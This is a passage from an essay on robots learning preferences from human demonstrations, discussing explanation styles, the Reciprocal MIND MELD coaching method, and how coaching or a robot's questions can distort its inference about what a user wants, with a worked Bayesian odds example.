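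The participants who taught the robot with the mug were also divided. One liked having "specific direction", another found it easier to repair a path the robot had shown, and a third gave the easiest demonstrations when the robot explained nothing. Letting users choose the kind of explanation seems natural, but if people can prefer unhelpful ones, the robot should also check which kind leads to better corrections.

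### When coaching changes the answer

The original MIND MELD corrects a person's steering after she has given it. Reciprocal MIND MELD goes further and teaches her to demonstrate better, by predicting how she will go wrong over a series of teaching tasks and giving her feedback after each one. According to Gombolay, this brings the robot's behaviour closer to what people expect.

Such coaching is right for Pete, who wants to avoid the laptop and can't yet control the joystick. It is riskier for the driver who likes to swing wide of obstacles, because MIND MELD would treat this as oversteering. The original method would at least keep a recording of what she did, which somebody could go back to. Once a coach has talked her out of swinging wide, her later demonstrations no longer show that she prefers it.

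A question can have the same effect without any coach. Suppose a robot starts with even odds between Ruth's reward and Omar's, and Omar takes the short route three times. With a beta of 1, each trip is 7.4 times as likely under his own reward as under Ruth's, so the odds should now be about 400 to 1 in favour of his. The robot then says it is unsure about the laptop. Omar takes this as a hint to be careful and steers round the laptop three times. If the robot assigns these trips a beta of 2, because he was paying attention this time, each is 55 times as likely under Ruth's reward. Taken together, the six trips give odds of about 400 to 1 that Omar wants what Ruth wants. The method of Merker and colleagues could be even further off, because it also discounts what his first three trips showed about the laptop.

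As a partial remedy, they propose asking whether a feature matters before asking for demonstrations of it. Omar could then say no. It would also help to keep the uncoached demonstrations and compare them with the later ones. If coaching makes Pete's trips steadier but leaves his route the same, it has probably improved his skill. If it changes Omar's route, the robot should ask him about the change before learning from the new trips.

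A changed route can reflect a real change in preference. Omar may have seen how far the coffee slops when the arm brakes and decided that the detour is worth it. His coached demonstrations would look the same if he were only being polite. The difference should show later, in whether he lets the robot take the long route or pushes the arm back towards the laptop when nobody is prompting him.
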